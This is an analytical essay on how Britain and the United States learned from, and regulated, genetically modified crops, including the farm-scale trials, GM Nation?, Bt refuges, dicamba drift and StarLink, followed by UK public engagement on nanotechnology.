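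In November 2003 Michael Meacher, who had been environment minister until that summer, asked for the results from the 17 per cent of conventional maize cases in which farmers had not used atrazine. The reply was that the published papers had not separated them out (Hansard, 2003). In March 2004 the Commons Environmental Audit Committee called the maize comparison invalid and said that the government should not permit planting until scientists had tested the crop again (BioCentury, *U.K. releases anti-GMO report*, 2004).

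The trial scientists published their own answer on the same day. In *Ban on triazine herbicides likely to reduce but not negate relative benefits*, Perry, Firbank and Champion (2004) reexamined the trial data to compare the ways farmers had controlled weeds. Atrazine applied before the maize came up had reduced weeds the most. Joe Perry told Times Higher Education (*GM maize less harmful to wildlife than conventional varieties, claims UK study*, 2004) that other conventional treatments reduced them less, but still more than the GM system did.

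This is only weak evidence against the charge that the whole maize result came from atrazine, because seventeen per cent of the maize fields is only about ten, far below the 60 that the team had thought necessary for each crop. The trials also could not show which weedkillers farmers would use after the ban. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, called the committee's criticisms misleading and asked it to withdraw them. But the MPs had found a real gap in the evidence on atrazine, and the government later attached a condition to its approval because of it.

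### The decision, and what became of the maize

In January 2004, the government's Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE) concluded that growing GM beet and rape as in the trials "would result in adverse effects on arable weed populations", and probably on animals further up the food chain, such as farmland birds, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The committee accepted GM maize if farmers managed it as in the trials, but wanted more work on what would happen after the herbicide atrazine was withdrawn, according to FarmingUK's *Soil Association responds to ACRE report*.

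Beckett followed this advice closely when she announced the decision on 9 March 2004. Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and rape anywhere in the EU under the weed control used in the trials. It agreed in principle to growing the maize, a cattle-feed variety called Chardon LL, on two conditions. Farmers had to grow it as in the trials or in another way that did no environmental harm. Its owner, Bayer CropScience, also had to monitor how weedkiller use on conventional maize changed, and provide new evidence if it wanted to renew its European consent, which expired in October 2006.

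Other requirements were still unsettled. Beckett wanted a code of practice with legal backing to keep GM and conventional crops apart. She also said the GM industry would have to pay for any scheme to compensate farmers whose crops lost value through GM contamination.

Three weeks later Bayer decided against growing GM crops in Britain. In a statement carried by SeedQuest, the company complained of "yet another 'open-ended' period of delay" that would make a five-year-old variety unprofitable. A company spokesman, quoted by eFeedLink (2004), said that nobody had yet set the distances between fields, the acceptable level of contamination or who would be liable for damage. He also said that the variety had lost its competitive edge because of the delay and that British demand was very limited anyway. The government now thought GM cultivation unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to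 CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*.

The GM crop with the best result for wildlife therefore failed too, largely for reasons unrelated to wildlife. It is uncertain how much the government's conditions contributed, because Bayer had a motive to blame them and admitted that the market was small. Supermarkets had also stopped using GM ingredients in their own-brand products. The official economic study had already concluded that public attitudes and retailers' policies would limit any short-term gain for farmers.

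### GM Nation?

The national debate, called *GM Nation?*, ran through June and July 2003. The government paid for it, and an independent board organised it. The board began with workshops in which members of the public, most of them not active on the issue, chose the questions. Six regional meetings followed, and then local groups organised more, bringing the total to over 600.

The organisers had to push for more time and money. One of them said in an Open University recording that they had got the budget doubled, which ended up at £500,000, and won a significant extension. Meacher said in the same recording that the government had kept the exercise small because it "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

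People returned 36,557 questionnaires. According to *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by GMWatch, a website that campaigns against the technology, 54 per cent of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. Another 18 per cent would accept them only if they could not contaminate other crops, and 13 per cent wanted scientists to study them further first. Two per cent found them acceptable in any circumstances, and 8 per cent were happy to eat GM food.

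The people who filled in the forms chose to do so, and many already had strong views. Coghlan (2003) reported in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. The industry's lobby group claimed that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the forms, but Malcolm Grant, the debate's chairman, denied this.

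The board had foreseen part of this problem, so it recruited 77 people with little involvement in the subject into ten discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings members chose what to read about GM crops and whom to talk to. They were less hostile than people at the public meetings, and wanted delay and further tests rather than a permanent ban.

The participants' attitudes hardened over the two weeks. They became more worried about all the risks that people usually associate with GM crops, and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term health effects. But they also became more willing to accept that GM might bring medical benefits and help developing countries. The board's headline message, that attitudes harden the more people engage with GM issues, leaves out these two favourable shifts.

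In a letter to the journal *Nature*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected to how the board had used these groups. According to the Open University, the board had treated them as a control group to show that the public's values were not very different from those of an activist minority, an inference Campbell and Townsend disputed. The organisers replied by playing down the claim that the groups validated the open meetings and stressing the groups' value for tracking how views changed. That was sensible, but the finding about hardening has no control group, because nobody followed similar people who had not spent two weeks on the subject. The members had also relied largely on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, so some of the hardening may reflect what they happened to read.

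### What the evaluators found

Straight after the debate, its official evaluators commissioned their own survey from the polling company MORI, which interviewed 1,363 people, selected to match the British population, in their homes. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it, 39 per cent did neither, and 11 per cent did not know or did not answer. 85 per cent thought that we do not know enough about the long-term effects on health, and 56 per cent agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries.

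In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared these answers with the open questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires did not fully represent British opinion. They found both outright opposition and a great deal of ambivalence, with no single public view. Their colleague Tom Horlick-Jones, who led the evaluation, still called the debate "an enormously important experiment" in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*. In *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) blamed the debate's faults on too little time and money, political pressure, and organisers who did not know enough about designing such an exercise.

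The questionnaires show which arguments mattered to people who cared enough to reply, but the 36,557 replies came from volunteers, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of the country agrees. A survey of 1,363 people can estimate that share to within about three percentage points if the sampling is sound. However, it mostly records the first reactions of people who had not studied the question, since only 19 per cent felt well informed about GM food. The discussion groups show how some people's thinking develops as they learn more, but 77 people are too few to represent the nation.

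The hardening of opinion seen in the ten groups did not appear in polls of the wider population. MORI asked about support for GM food three times in 2003. Opposition fell from 56 per cent in February to 46 per cent in June and 36 per cent in the evaluators' survey that summer. Support hardly moved, while the share who took neither side rose from 25 to 39 per cent. These figures do not show that the debate reduced opposition, because the earlier polls belonged to a different series and the preceding questions in a survey can affect people's answers.

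Concern, by contrast, seems to have risen. The share of people giving one of the two highest ratings for concern about GM food was 37 per cent in the university researchers' 2002 survey and 51 per cent in 2003, although the first survey used the term "genetically engineered" and put the question to only 296 people. People can become more worried about a technology without becoming more opposed to it. The share who felt well informed was 18 per cent in 2002 and 19 per cent just after the debate, so whatever the participants learned did not spread far.

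This evidence covers what people think after reading or talking about GM crops. Hardly any of them had lived near a GM field, so the debate provides little evidence about how exposure to the crops affects opinion.

### Who learned, and what changed the decision

Ecologists learned from the trials how herbicide-tolerant crops would affect British fields, and the government learned it from them. Ministers had wanted to keep GM crops as an option, but the evidence led them to oppose two of the three crops tested, beet and rape. If hostile public opinion alone had driven the decision, they would probably have opposed the third, maize, too.

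*GM Nation?* had much less effect. The cabinet committee approved the maize while acknowledging, in a leaked minute, that the public was "unlikely to be receptive to this decision". Beckett told MPs that the debate was meant to explore people's concerns and had never been a referendum. She did promise strict rules on labelling, separation and compensation, which participants had asked for, and uncertainty over those rules contributed to the maize being abandoned. But an expert commission had recommended similar rules in November 2003, so she might well have adopted them without a debate.

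The timing limited what the debate could achieve. The public meetings ended in July 2003 and the board reported in September, three weeks before the trial results came out. Some of the environmental testing that participants asked for had already been done, but they could not yet see the results. Many also suspected that the government had already made up its mind. The evaluators say the government pledged to take lay views into account, but nobody had explained how it would weigh them alongside the trials.

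Public opinion did have power, mainly through retailers. They had dropped GM ingredients before *GM Nation?* began, and companies could see that a crop nobody would buy was not worth a long dispute over liability.

Britain could act on the trial results with little disruption because no British farmer yet depended on the crops. It was also likely to act because the technology was still easy to stop, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. Waiting meant giving up fairly little, since the official study described the benefits of the available crops to British farmers as "small and limited". The same delay would sacrifice far more with a technology that offered large benefits.

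Even trials on this scale left GM oilseed rape seed in the soil, where it can survive for years and come up as a weed in later crops. In 2003 the scientists warned that fields used two years earlier might still produce too many GM plants to meet proposed purity limits, and the environment department asked farmers not to sow rape there that year. Scientists and officials noticed the problem, traced it and changed a practice within months, on a few dozen farms rather than across the country.

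The trials had also shown that conventional crops and weedkillers could harm wildlife just as much, but this broader lesson about farming had less effect. Beckett promised to consider the matter. Keeping GM crops out avoided one further pressure on farmland birds, but the government's index of their numbers has continued to fall.

### Gene editing and the later rules

The rules stayed strict for more than a decade before a newer technique, gene editing, revived the debate. Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the EU's existing GM law. Britain was still a member and had to follow the ruling.

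Boris Johnson promised to free British bioscience from "anti-genetic modification rules" in his first speech as prime minister in 2019. The government opened a consultation on gene editing in January 2021, within days of Britain leaving the EU's single market. Most of the individuals who replied wanted to keep regulating gene-edited organisms as GM, but ministers, as in 2004, did not treat the replies as a vote.

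The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act followed in 2023. It exempts "precision bred" organisms from the GM rules if traditional breeding or natural processes could have produced the same genetic changes. The regulations implementing it for plants took effect in England in November 2025. A company must have the plant's status confirmed and obtain separate authorisation before selling it as food or feed, but shops do not have to label the food as precision bred. Scotland and Wales kept the older rules for growing and selling such plants.

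The EU has moved in the same direction more slowly. In July 2023 the European Commission proposed a law on what it calls new genomic techniques, and in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional agreement. The agreement would treat edited plants much like ordinary plants if their changes are limited and conventional breeding could also have produced them. It would require labels on the seed of these plants but not on the food. Other edited plants would remain under stricter GM rules.

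Scientific advice supported both changes. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2020 that the simpler kinds of gene editing posed no new hazards compared with conventional breeding, and Britain's advisers took a similar view. England and the EU had much the same evidence, but England finished its law years earlier, so politics explains the difference in timing better than evidence does. Brexit gave British ministers both the power to change the rules and a reason to show that they were using it, while the EU had to settle disputes over patents and labelling among 27 governments. European farmers had grown almost no gene-edited crops outside trials, so neither side's decision was based on experience of growing them safely.

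The two laws also differ on the one hazard that the British trials measured. The EU text excludes edited herbicide-tolerant plants from the lighter regime. England's Act does not, so a company could sell an edited herbicide-tolerant beet without first showing how the weed control used with it would affect wildlife in the field. The weedkiller itself would still need approval.

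## Genetically modified crops in the United States: mass planting first

Companies put GM soybeans, maize and cotton on general sale in the United States in 1996. In 2001, while British scientists were still running field trials, American farmers sowed 68 per cent of their soybean land with herbicide-tolerant GM seed. Congress passed no new law for GM crops, because the government had decided in 1986 that existing laws were enough. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) checked whether a new plant might become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated any pesticide involved, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invited companies to consult it about food safety. The FDA had decided in 1992 that GM food needed no special label, so most shoppers could not tell when they were eating it.

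Farmers bought seeds with two main traits. One was herbicide tolerance, the trait in the British trials. The other was insect resistance, which comes from a gene of the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. A Bt plant makes a protein that destroys the gut of certain caterpillars and beetles that eat it but does little or no harm to most other animals.

Herbicide-tolerant soybeans already covered 17 per cent of the soybean area in 1997, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. Herbicide-tolerant maize spread more slowly and covered only 8 per cent of the maize area in 2001, according to the agency's *Adoption of genetically engineered corn in the United States, by trait, 2000–24*.

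| Share of US planted area | 2001 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant soybeans | 68% | 96% |
| Herbicide-tolerant cotton | 56% | 93% |
| Herbicide-tolerant maize | 8% | 92% |
| Bt cotton | 37% | 91% |
| Bt maize | 19% | 87% |

Scientists knew from older pesticides that both traits had a weakness. When farmers use a poison everywhere, it kills every pest except the few that resist it, and those few then breed. EPA dealt with this problem in advance for Bt crops but not for herbicide-tolerant ones, largely because of how the law divided the work. A Bt plant makes its own pesticide, so EPA could attach conditions to the seed. With herbicide-tolerant crops, farmers spray the pesticide on the plants, and the main one, glyphosate, had been on the market since the 1970s.

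### How a refuge works

EPA's main condition was that farmers plant a refuge, an area of the same crop without the Bt gene, where susceptible insects can survive. The reason for deliberately protecting a pest is genetic.

Each insect has two copies of the gene that affects resistance to the Bt toxin, one from each parent. Each copy is either the normal form, s, or a rare form, r, that can protect against the toxin. If one copy in 1,000 is r, about one insect in a million has two r copies (rr), and about one in 500 has only one (rs). When resistance is recessive, meaning an insect needs two r copies to be protected, only rr insects survive on Bt plants.

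Suppose a million larvae feed on cotton. If all the cotton is Bt, the only survivors are rr. They can mate only with one another, so all their offspring are rr, and the crop stops working against that population within a generation. If 5 per cent of the cotton is ordinary, about 50,000 larvae survive there, nearly all of them ss. The lone rr moth from the Bt cotton will almost certainly mate with one of these. Their offspring inherit one copy of the gene from each parent, so they are rs, and Bt plants kill them.

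The r form still becomes slightly more common, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.02 in 1,000, because the rr moth survived when its neighbours did not. Repeating the calculation shows that r takes about 60 generations to make up half of all copies, or about 250 with a refuge of 20 per cent.

The result depends heavily on resistance being recessive. If one copy of r were enough to protect an insect, about 1,900 larvae would survive on the Bt cotton in the first generation instead of one. Even with the 5 per cent refuge, the frequency of r would pass one half in three generations. Seed companies therefore try to make plants toxic enough to kill rs insects too, which makes resistance recessive in practice.

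Real insects are more complicated than this. Some resistant insects do badly without the toxin, and others survive on Bt plants but grow poorly. Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, found that both traits are associated with slower evolution of resistance in the field. The refuge also has to be close enough for its moths to reach the survivors.

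EPA relies on seed companies to police refuges, as *Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) describes in a comparison of four countries. To sell Bt seed, a company must require farmers by contract to plant refuges, check that they do, test insects for resistance, report every year and have a plan for when resistance appears. Most approvals expire, so the company has to show EPA the results to renew them. In the terms of the worked example, EPA raised the detection probability by making monitoring a condition of sale.

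### Where resistance came late and where it came early

In the late 1990s, modellers predicted that pests could become resistant to Bt crops in as little as three years. In *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik (2025) contrasts this prediction with what happened to the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that feeds on cotton, in the three largest cotton-producing countries.

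The pink bollworm has not become resistant to Bt cotton in the United States in more than 28 years, though early resistance seemed likely in Arizona. The insect has five generations a year there and eats little except cotton, and researchers had already bred resistant ones in the laboratory. But between 70 and 100 per cent of Bt fields complied with the refuge rules, depending on the region, according to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*.

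Refuges account for only the first ten of those years, but they gave growers time to get rid of the insect. Growers had driven the wider eradication programme since 2002, according to *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique*. From 2006 the programme's managers released 11.4 billion sterile moths over Arizona's cotton, so that any survivor would probably mate without producing young. Inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 cotton bolls between 2010 and 2018, and USDA declared the pest eradicated.

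India also required refuges, but few farmers planted them. Seed companies supplied the ordinary seed in a separate bag, nobody had to check whether farmers sowed it, and dealers sold unapproved Bt seed with no refuge seed. Scientists found resistant pink bollworm in Gujarat in 2009, seven years after the official launch of Bt cotton. The insect also evolved resistance to a newer cotton with two Bt toxins in less than ten years.

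In China the government never required refuges, and resistance began to rise. Farmers then began planting second-generation hybrid seed because it was cheaper. A quarter of this seed grows into plants without the Bt gene, so the farmers had accidentally created a refuge, and resistance fell. This is the most convincing of the three cases because the refuge changed while the insect and the country stayed the same.

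American regulators did worse with the cotton bollworm, *Helicoverpa zea*. Bt cotton was never toxic enough to kill nearly all the caterpillars with one copy of a resistance gene, so larger refuges were needed, yet EPA allowed refuges as small as 4 per cent. Resistance appeared by 2002. Australia, which faced two close relatives of the same pest, kept 70 per cent of its cotton free of Bt until a variety with two toxins was ready, then replaced the old variety in a single year. American farmers grew the old and new varieties side by side for eight years, so the bollworm could evolve resistance to one toxin at a time. It now resists both, while the Australian pests remained susceptible.

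Tabashnik and two colleagues counted the results worldwide in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023), treating each combination of one pest, one toxin and one country as a case. By 2020, 26 of the 73 cases had reached what they call practical resistance, up from 3 in 2005. This means that more than half the insects in at least one population are resistant and the crop protects less well in the field. Another 17 cases showed early signs of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. The 26 cases involve only 11 species, because a species that overcomes several toxins is counted several times.

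Of the 18 cases in which pests developed practical resistance to Bt maize, 10 were in the United States, according to Inf'OGM, a French news site critical of GM crops. The western corn rootworm, a beetle, now resists every Bt toxin that American companies sell against it. Only one Bt toxin still works well against the cotton bollworm, and researchers have found early signs of resistance to it.

Poor compliance explains part of this. A farmer who plants a refuge loses some yield that year, while the benefit comes later and goes to every farmer in the district. The penalty was also weak. A company had to stop selling Bt seed to a farmer caught without a proper refuge twice in five years, but the farmer could then buy it from a competitor. Good ordinary seed became harder to find as companies put their best breeding into Bt varieties. Companies have since sold more Bt seed already mixed with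 ordinary seed, so farmers who plant it can't skip the refuge, although a caterpillar that crawls from plant to plant may eat a dose of the toxin it can survive.

### Weeds with no such rule

Farmers who bought herbicide-tolerant seed had no comparable duty. *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity* (Schütte, Eckerstorfer and colleagues, 2017), a review written mostly by staff of European environment agencies, reports that the industry told farmers glyphosate-resistant weeds would not evolve, or at least not quickly. The claim had some basis, since few resistant weeds had appeared in two decades of glyphosate use. But farmers had never before sprayed it over growing crops on most of the country's soybean land, year after year. Many alternated glyphosate-tolerant soybeans with glyphosate-tolerant maize, so the weeds were exposed to glyphosate even when farmers rotated crops.

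Glyphosate-resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware soybeans by 2000. In Georgia surveys, five of the ten most troublesome weeds in cotton changed between 1995 and 2005, according to García-Ruiz, Loureiro and colleagues (2018), in *Weeds and ground-dwelling predators′ response to two different weed management systems*. Weeds that glyphosate killed had dropped off the list, and weeds that it did not control well had replaced them, including resistant Palmer amaranth, which can grow three inches a day.

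Herbicide use fell in the first years, as glyphosate replaced other products, and then rose as the weeds spread. Between 1998 and 2013, the weight of herbicide used per hectare rose by 64 per cent on herbicide-tolerant soybeans, compared with 19 per cent on conventional ones. These figures show that the early reduction did not last, but weight is a poor measure of harm because some herbicides may be far more toxic per kilogram than others.

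The industry responded with seed that also tolerates a second or third herbicide, mainly 2,4-D and dicamba, which are old products that can drift onto a neighbour's land. EPA did learn something. When it approved a mixture of 2,4-D and glyphosate for tolerant crops in 2014, it required the manufacturer to look for resistant weeds, report them and plan how to deal with them. By then herbicide-tolerant crops had been on sale for 18 years, and Bt crops had been subject to similar requirements for years.

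### Dicamba

Farmers had used the herbicide dicamba since the 1960s, mostly before planting, because it evaporates in warm weather and can travel far from the field. Monsanto, which had developed the first glyphosate-tolerant crops, bred soybeans and cotton that survive dicamba and developed a less volatile formula to spray over them in summer. It started selling the seed before EPA had approved the new formula, and some farmers sprayed older versions illegally. Missouri received its first dicamba complaint on 22 June 2016 and had received 130 by the end of the year, according to *Dicamba Update* (2017).

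Later in 2016, EPA approved the new formula for two years. In 2017 farmers planted about 25 million acres of the tolerant crops, and the damage spread. Using figures from the states, Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, counted 2,708 official investigations and about 3.6 million acres of injured soybeans. Indiana had received between three and eight dicamba complaints a year from 2013 to 2016. In *2017‐18 Dicamba Review*, Scott (2018) told the state's pesticide board that 2017 was a record year for herbicide drift of all kinds.

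People noticed the harm within a season and traced it to its cause, because dicamba visibly cups soybean leaves and the injured farmer usually knows who sprayed next door. But EPA estimated that it heard of only about one incident in 25, after comparing its own reports with a USDA survey of soybean growers, according to Feedstuffs' *Further EPA dicamba restrictions could be coming*.

Correction was much slower. EPA renewed the approval in 2018 with extra restrictions. In June 2020 a federal appeals court struck it down, in the middle of a growing season for which farmers had already bought the seed. EPA approved dicamba again that autumn, with stricter rules. For 2021 it received about 3,500 reports, covering more than a million acres of soybeans, and concluded there was "little change in number, severity, or geographic extent". Its inspector general had already criticised the 2018 decision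 for failing to disclose and address risks that the agency knew about.

EPA left the approval in place. A federal court in Arizona overturned it in February 2024 because the agency had not followed the required procedure. Summer spraying stopped after farmers had used up existing stocks. EPA allowed it again with a fourth approval on 6 February 2026. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, the new conditions halve the yearly dose, double the required amount of an additive that slows evaporation, and ban spraying when the forecast reaches 95°F. Environmental groups have already sued.

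The latest approval has some features of a staged release. It lasts two growing seasons, and EPA says in *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* that it will study the damage reports and then continue, tighten or revoke the approval. EPA also acknowledges there that past use caused environmental damage. But earlier approvals were also temporary, and EPA renewed them after bad seasons. Short approvals can also protect a decision from court review. The first lawsuit, against the 2016 approval, was unfinished when that approval expired and a new one replaced it.

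Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, may also have influenced the new rules. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Documents* (2026) reports on records that the group obtained by suing EPA. The agency offered Bayer a range of possible restrictions, and the final rules closely resembled the ones the company preferred in May 2025. The group is a party to the litigation, and regulators commonly discuss label terms with manufacturers, so the records do not prove that EPA disregarded its evidence. But they make it harder to attribute the rules only to what the agency learned from ten years of damage.

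Courts can also make a company pay, which gives it a reason to change. In 2020 Bayer agreed to pay up to $400 million to settle claims over dicamba drift. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court curbed thousands of separate suits accusing Bayer of failing to warn that glyphosate causes cancer, as Hickman (2026) reported in *Analysis-Pesticide makers stack wins against US environmental, public health groups*. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called glyphosate a probable carcinogen in 2015, but the European Food Safety Authority disagreed.

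### Why farmers could not easily turn back

By the time glyphosate was failing against resistant weeds, farmers had arranged their work around it. Spraying one herbicide over the growing crop had replaced several products and a good deal of ploughing. This saved fuel and labour, and some farmers used the spare hours to earn money off the farm. Returning to the older methods meant giving up those hours and facing worse weeds than before. Resistant weeds leave seed in the soil, so they keep coming up even after a farmer stops using glyphosate.

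The seed market also makes it awkward to drop one trait and keep the other. In 2025, 84 per cent of American maize and 87 per cent of cotton carried both traits in the same seed.

Dicamba created a more unusual kind of lock-in, because the damage it caused led farmers to buy the seed that tolerated it. Farmers whose soybeans had been damaged two years in a row planted tolerant seed to protect their crops. Bradley told KCUR (2017), a public radio station in Kansas City, that these farmers felt they could not live through it again. Monsanto expected the tolerant area to double to 40 million acres in 2018. Each farmer who switched left the remaining neighbours more exposed, and also left one fewer person with a reason to complain. A later fall in complaints could therefore mean that there were fewer vulnerable soybeans, even with as much dicamba in the air as before.

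American farmers learned some valuable lessons from using the crops, including which seed was profitable and how to run bigger farms with less labour. They also learned that relying on one herbicide was a mistake, but no farmer could act on that lesson alone, because resistant weeds spread from farms that had not changed their practices. Carrière and colleagues note that growers take resistance rules much more seriously after living through a crisis in which no pesticide works. By then, pesticides have already lost most of the effectiveness that the rules were meant to protect.

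### How fair is the comparison?

Refuges probably would not have kept glyphosate effective. A refuge works when resistance is recessive and susceptible insects fly in to mate with the survivors. Glyphosate resistance in weeds is often at least partly dominant, so a single copy of the gene helps a weed survive, and in the calculation above a refuge then delays resistance by only a few generations. Many weeds also pollinate themselves. A weed refuge would be a patch of weeds that reduced the farmer's yield and dropped seed for years.

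EPA could have set other rules, such as a limit on how many years in a row a farmer relied on glyphosate, or a requirement that companies search for resistant weeds and report them, which it imposed in 2014. It is uncertain whether such rules would have worked, given how many farmers ignored the refuge rules. The comparison is therefore good evidence that regulators can foresee a problem and organise monitoring before mass release, but weaker evidence that the missing rule caused the resistant weeds. The pink bollworm case, with one pest under three different regimes, is better evidence of what a rule can achieve.

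Even in Arizona, success depended on much more than the rule. The state had organised growers, a pest that ate almost nothing but cotton, and a toxin that killed nearly every susceptible larva. India, by contrast, had more than seven million Bt cotton growers, many of them poor, and an illegal seed trade.

### StarLink

StarLink was a Bt maize containing a toxin, Cry9C, that withstood heat and digestion better than other Bt proteins. Food allergens often share those properties, so in 1998 the EPA approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but not for people to eat. Farmers and grain merchants then had to keep StarLink apart from other yellow maize in a system built to mix different varieties. Some growers later said nobody had told them about the restriction.

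A coalition of campaign groups, not EPA or the company, discovered the failure. In September 2000 the coalition announced that a laboratory it had hired had found StarLink DNA in supermarket taco shells. Kraft, which sold the shells, confirmed the result and recalled them, and other companies withdrew about 300 products. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than half a per cent of the country's maize land.

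The cost was large for such a small area. Japan and South Korea, both large buyers, cut their purchases. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith later estimated that the episode lowered American maize prices by nearly 7 per cent for at least a year. StarLink's makers paid about $110 million to settle with farmers who had lost money because of it without growing it. Within weeks of the discovery the maker, Aventis, gave up its approval to sell the seed, and in 2001 EPA announced that it would no longer approve a crop only for animal feed if people might also eat it.

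This comes close to a full example of societal learning. Somebody noticed the problem and traced it, a rule changed within months, and StarLink largely disappeared from the food supply over the following years. But the lesson was narrow. In 2006, traces of an experimental GM rice that nobody was selling turned up in American long-grain rice, and Bayer eventually agreed to pay farmers $750 million.

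The EPA acted within months on StarLink corn but was still approving the herbicide dicamba after ten years, even though the evidence of actual damage was far stronger for dicamba. Few farmers grew StarLink and none needed it, while tens of millions of acres depended on dicamba by the time its harms were clear. This is the Collingridge dilemma within a single regulator, and it suggests that how many people already rely on a product affects regulators' decisions at least as much as how well they understand the harm.

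### What shoppers could have learned

People began to report allergic reactions to maize products only after the StarLink recalls were publicized. Before then, neither someone who got a rash after eating tacos nor their doctor had reason to suspect Cry9C, a protein that was not supposed to be in the food. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated 28 people whose symptoms could have been allergic and had blood from 17 of them tested. None showed an allergy to Cry9C. EPA's scientific advisers thought the test made an allergy less likely but did not rule it out.

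By the early 2000s most Americans ate food made from GM maize or soya, often as oil, starch or syrup, without knowing it. They could learn nothing from this exposure, because people who do not know what they have eaten cannot connect it with how they feel or decide to avoid it. Their lack of complaint is therefore weak evidence that the food was safe or that they accepted it.

Researchers could learn more by comparing populations, but only because Europe had held back on GM food. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine compared disease trends in the United States and Canada with those in Britain and western Europe, where people ate far less of it. They found no difference in cancers, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease or several other conditions that they could attribute to GM crops. This is reassuring evidence against large effects, but other differences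 in diet and health care between the two continents could easily mask a small one.

In 2016, 20 years after the crops arrived, Congress passed a national disclosure law that overrode a stricter one in Vermont. Food companies had to comply from January 2022. They can print the word "bioengineered" or a symbol, or give shoppers a code to scan or a number to text. Restaurant meals are exempt, as is meat from animals that ate GM feed. USDA also exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, when tests could no longer detect modified DNA in them, but a federal appeals court ruled in October 2025 that the department was wrong to exempt them. These ingredients were the most common way people ate GM crops, and for most of the period packages carried no label identifying them as GM.

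## Nanotechnology: citizen panels while products were already on sale

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. At that size, familiar substances can behave in new ways. For example, zinc oxide, a white powder used in sunscreen, becomes transparent on the skin.

In the summer of 2003, while *GM Nation?* was under way, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology's benefits and risks. It had reason to expect controversy. ETC Group, a Canadian organisation known for its campaigns against GM crops, had called in 2002 for a halt to new products containing manufactured nanoparticles, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had just popularised the idea of tiny robots that multiply out of control.

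In their 2004 report, the two academies worried mainly about free nanoparticles, which are not fixed inside another material, because scientists knew little about how toxic these particles were or where they went. The academies advised against releasing them into the environment, as far as possible, until more was known. They also wanted a public debate "before deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear", as the physicist Richard Jones recalls in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* on his blog, Soft Machines.

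### The case for going upstream

The academies were recommending upstream engagement, which brings the public in while research is still under way and before products and interests are fixed. James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis had argued for it in *See Through Science* (2004), a pamphlet from the think tank Demos. They believed that the public debate about GM crops came too late to influence how companies developed them. *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) adds that many people had objected to the crops and also to the interests and assumptions behind them.

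The government also had a commercial motive. In its 2004 science strategy, it warned that public scepticism might hold back technologies that were ready to exploit, and in its reply to the academies it wrote of "securing a future for nanotechnologies". In *Open Engagement*, Marris and Rose (2010) distinguish three reasons for consulting the public: citizens have a right to a say, consultation may reduce conflict, and outsiders may spot practical problems that specialists miss. Only the third has much to do with learning about risk. A ministry that mainly wants to avoid conflict can count a consultation as a success if no conflict follows, even if the ministry has learned nothing.

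Members of the public had GM food in mind too. *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies* (Schwarz-Plaschg, 2018) lists eleven comparisons that came up when an Austrian group discussed nanotechnology in food. Five were with GM food, and the others included asbestos, nuclear energy and X-rays. People who knew almost nothing about nanoparticles could still ask who would profit and whether products would be labelled honestly.

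The British nanotechnology panels were only partly upstream, because skin creams and cleaning products already contained nanoparticles. Panelists were surprised to learn that manufacturers did not have to disclose this on labels. Some of them had probably used such products already.

### NanoJury UK

Sixteen residents of Calderdale, in West Yorkshire, served on NanoJury UK in June and July 2005. Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre and Greenpeace started the project, and researchers from Newcastle University ran the sessions. The jurors spent eight evenings on young people and crime, a subject they chose, and then ten sessions on nanotechnology, during which they questioned six witnesses. The project cost about £45,000 and took a good deal of unpaid staff time.

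NanoJury UK's *Our provisional recommendations* lists twenty proposals. The jury fully supported six, including plain-English labels for manufactured nanoparticles, safety tests that treat each one as a new substance, and more openness about public spending on research. Most jurors supported another four, while some were uncertain. The other ten, including fewer ethical controls and rationing the use of communication technologies, had only weak support.

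The jurors did not ask for a moratorium, although a witness from ETC Group had argued for one. Four of them presented the results in London that September and said they would be very positive about nanotechnology if its safety could be assured, according to *Nanojury UK*, Jones's account on Soft Machines. One of the four, a taxi driver named Mohammed Alyas, told the audience that the word "nano" had meant nothing to him at first, openDemocracy reported.

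Adrian Butt, chair of the group that coordinated nanotechnology policy across government, promised to put the recommendations to its meetings and report back. He also warned that such exercises provide "social intelligence" and do not determine policy by themselves. Almost two years later, Gavelin and colleagues found that the jury still had no reply. One reason was that no part of government thought it was responsible for broad matters such as the direction of research spending, as NanoJury UK (2005) noted in its report on the launch.

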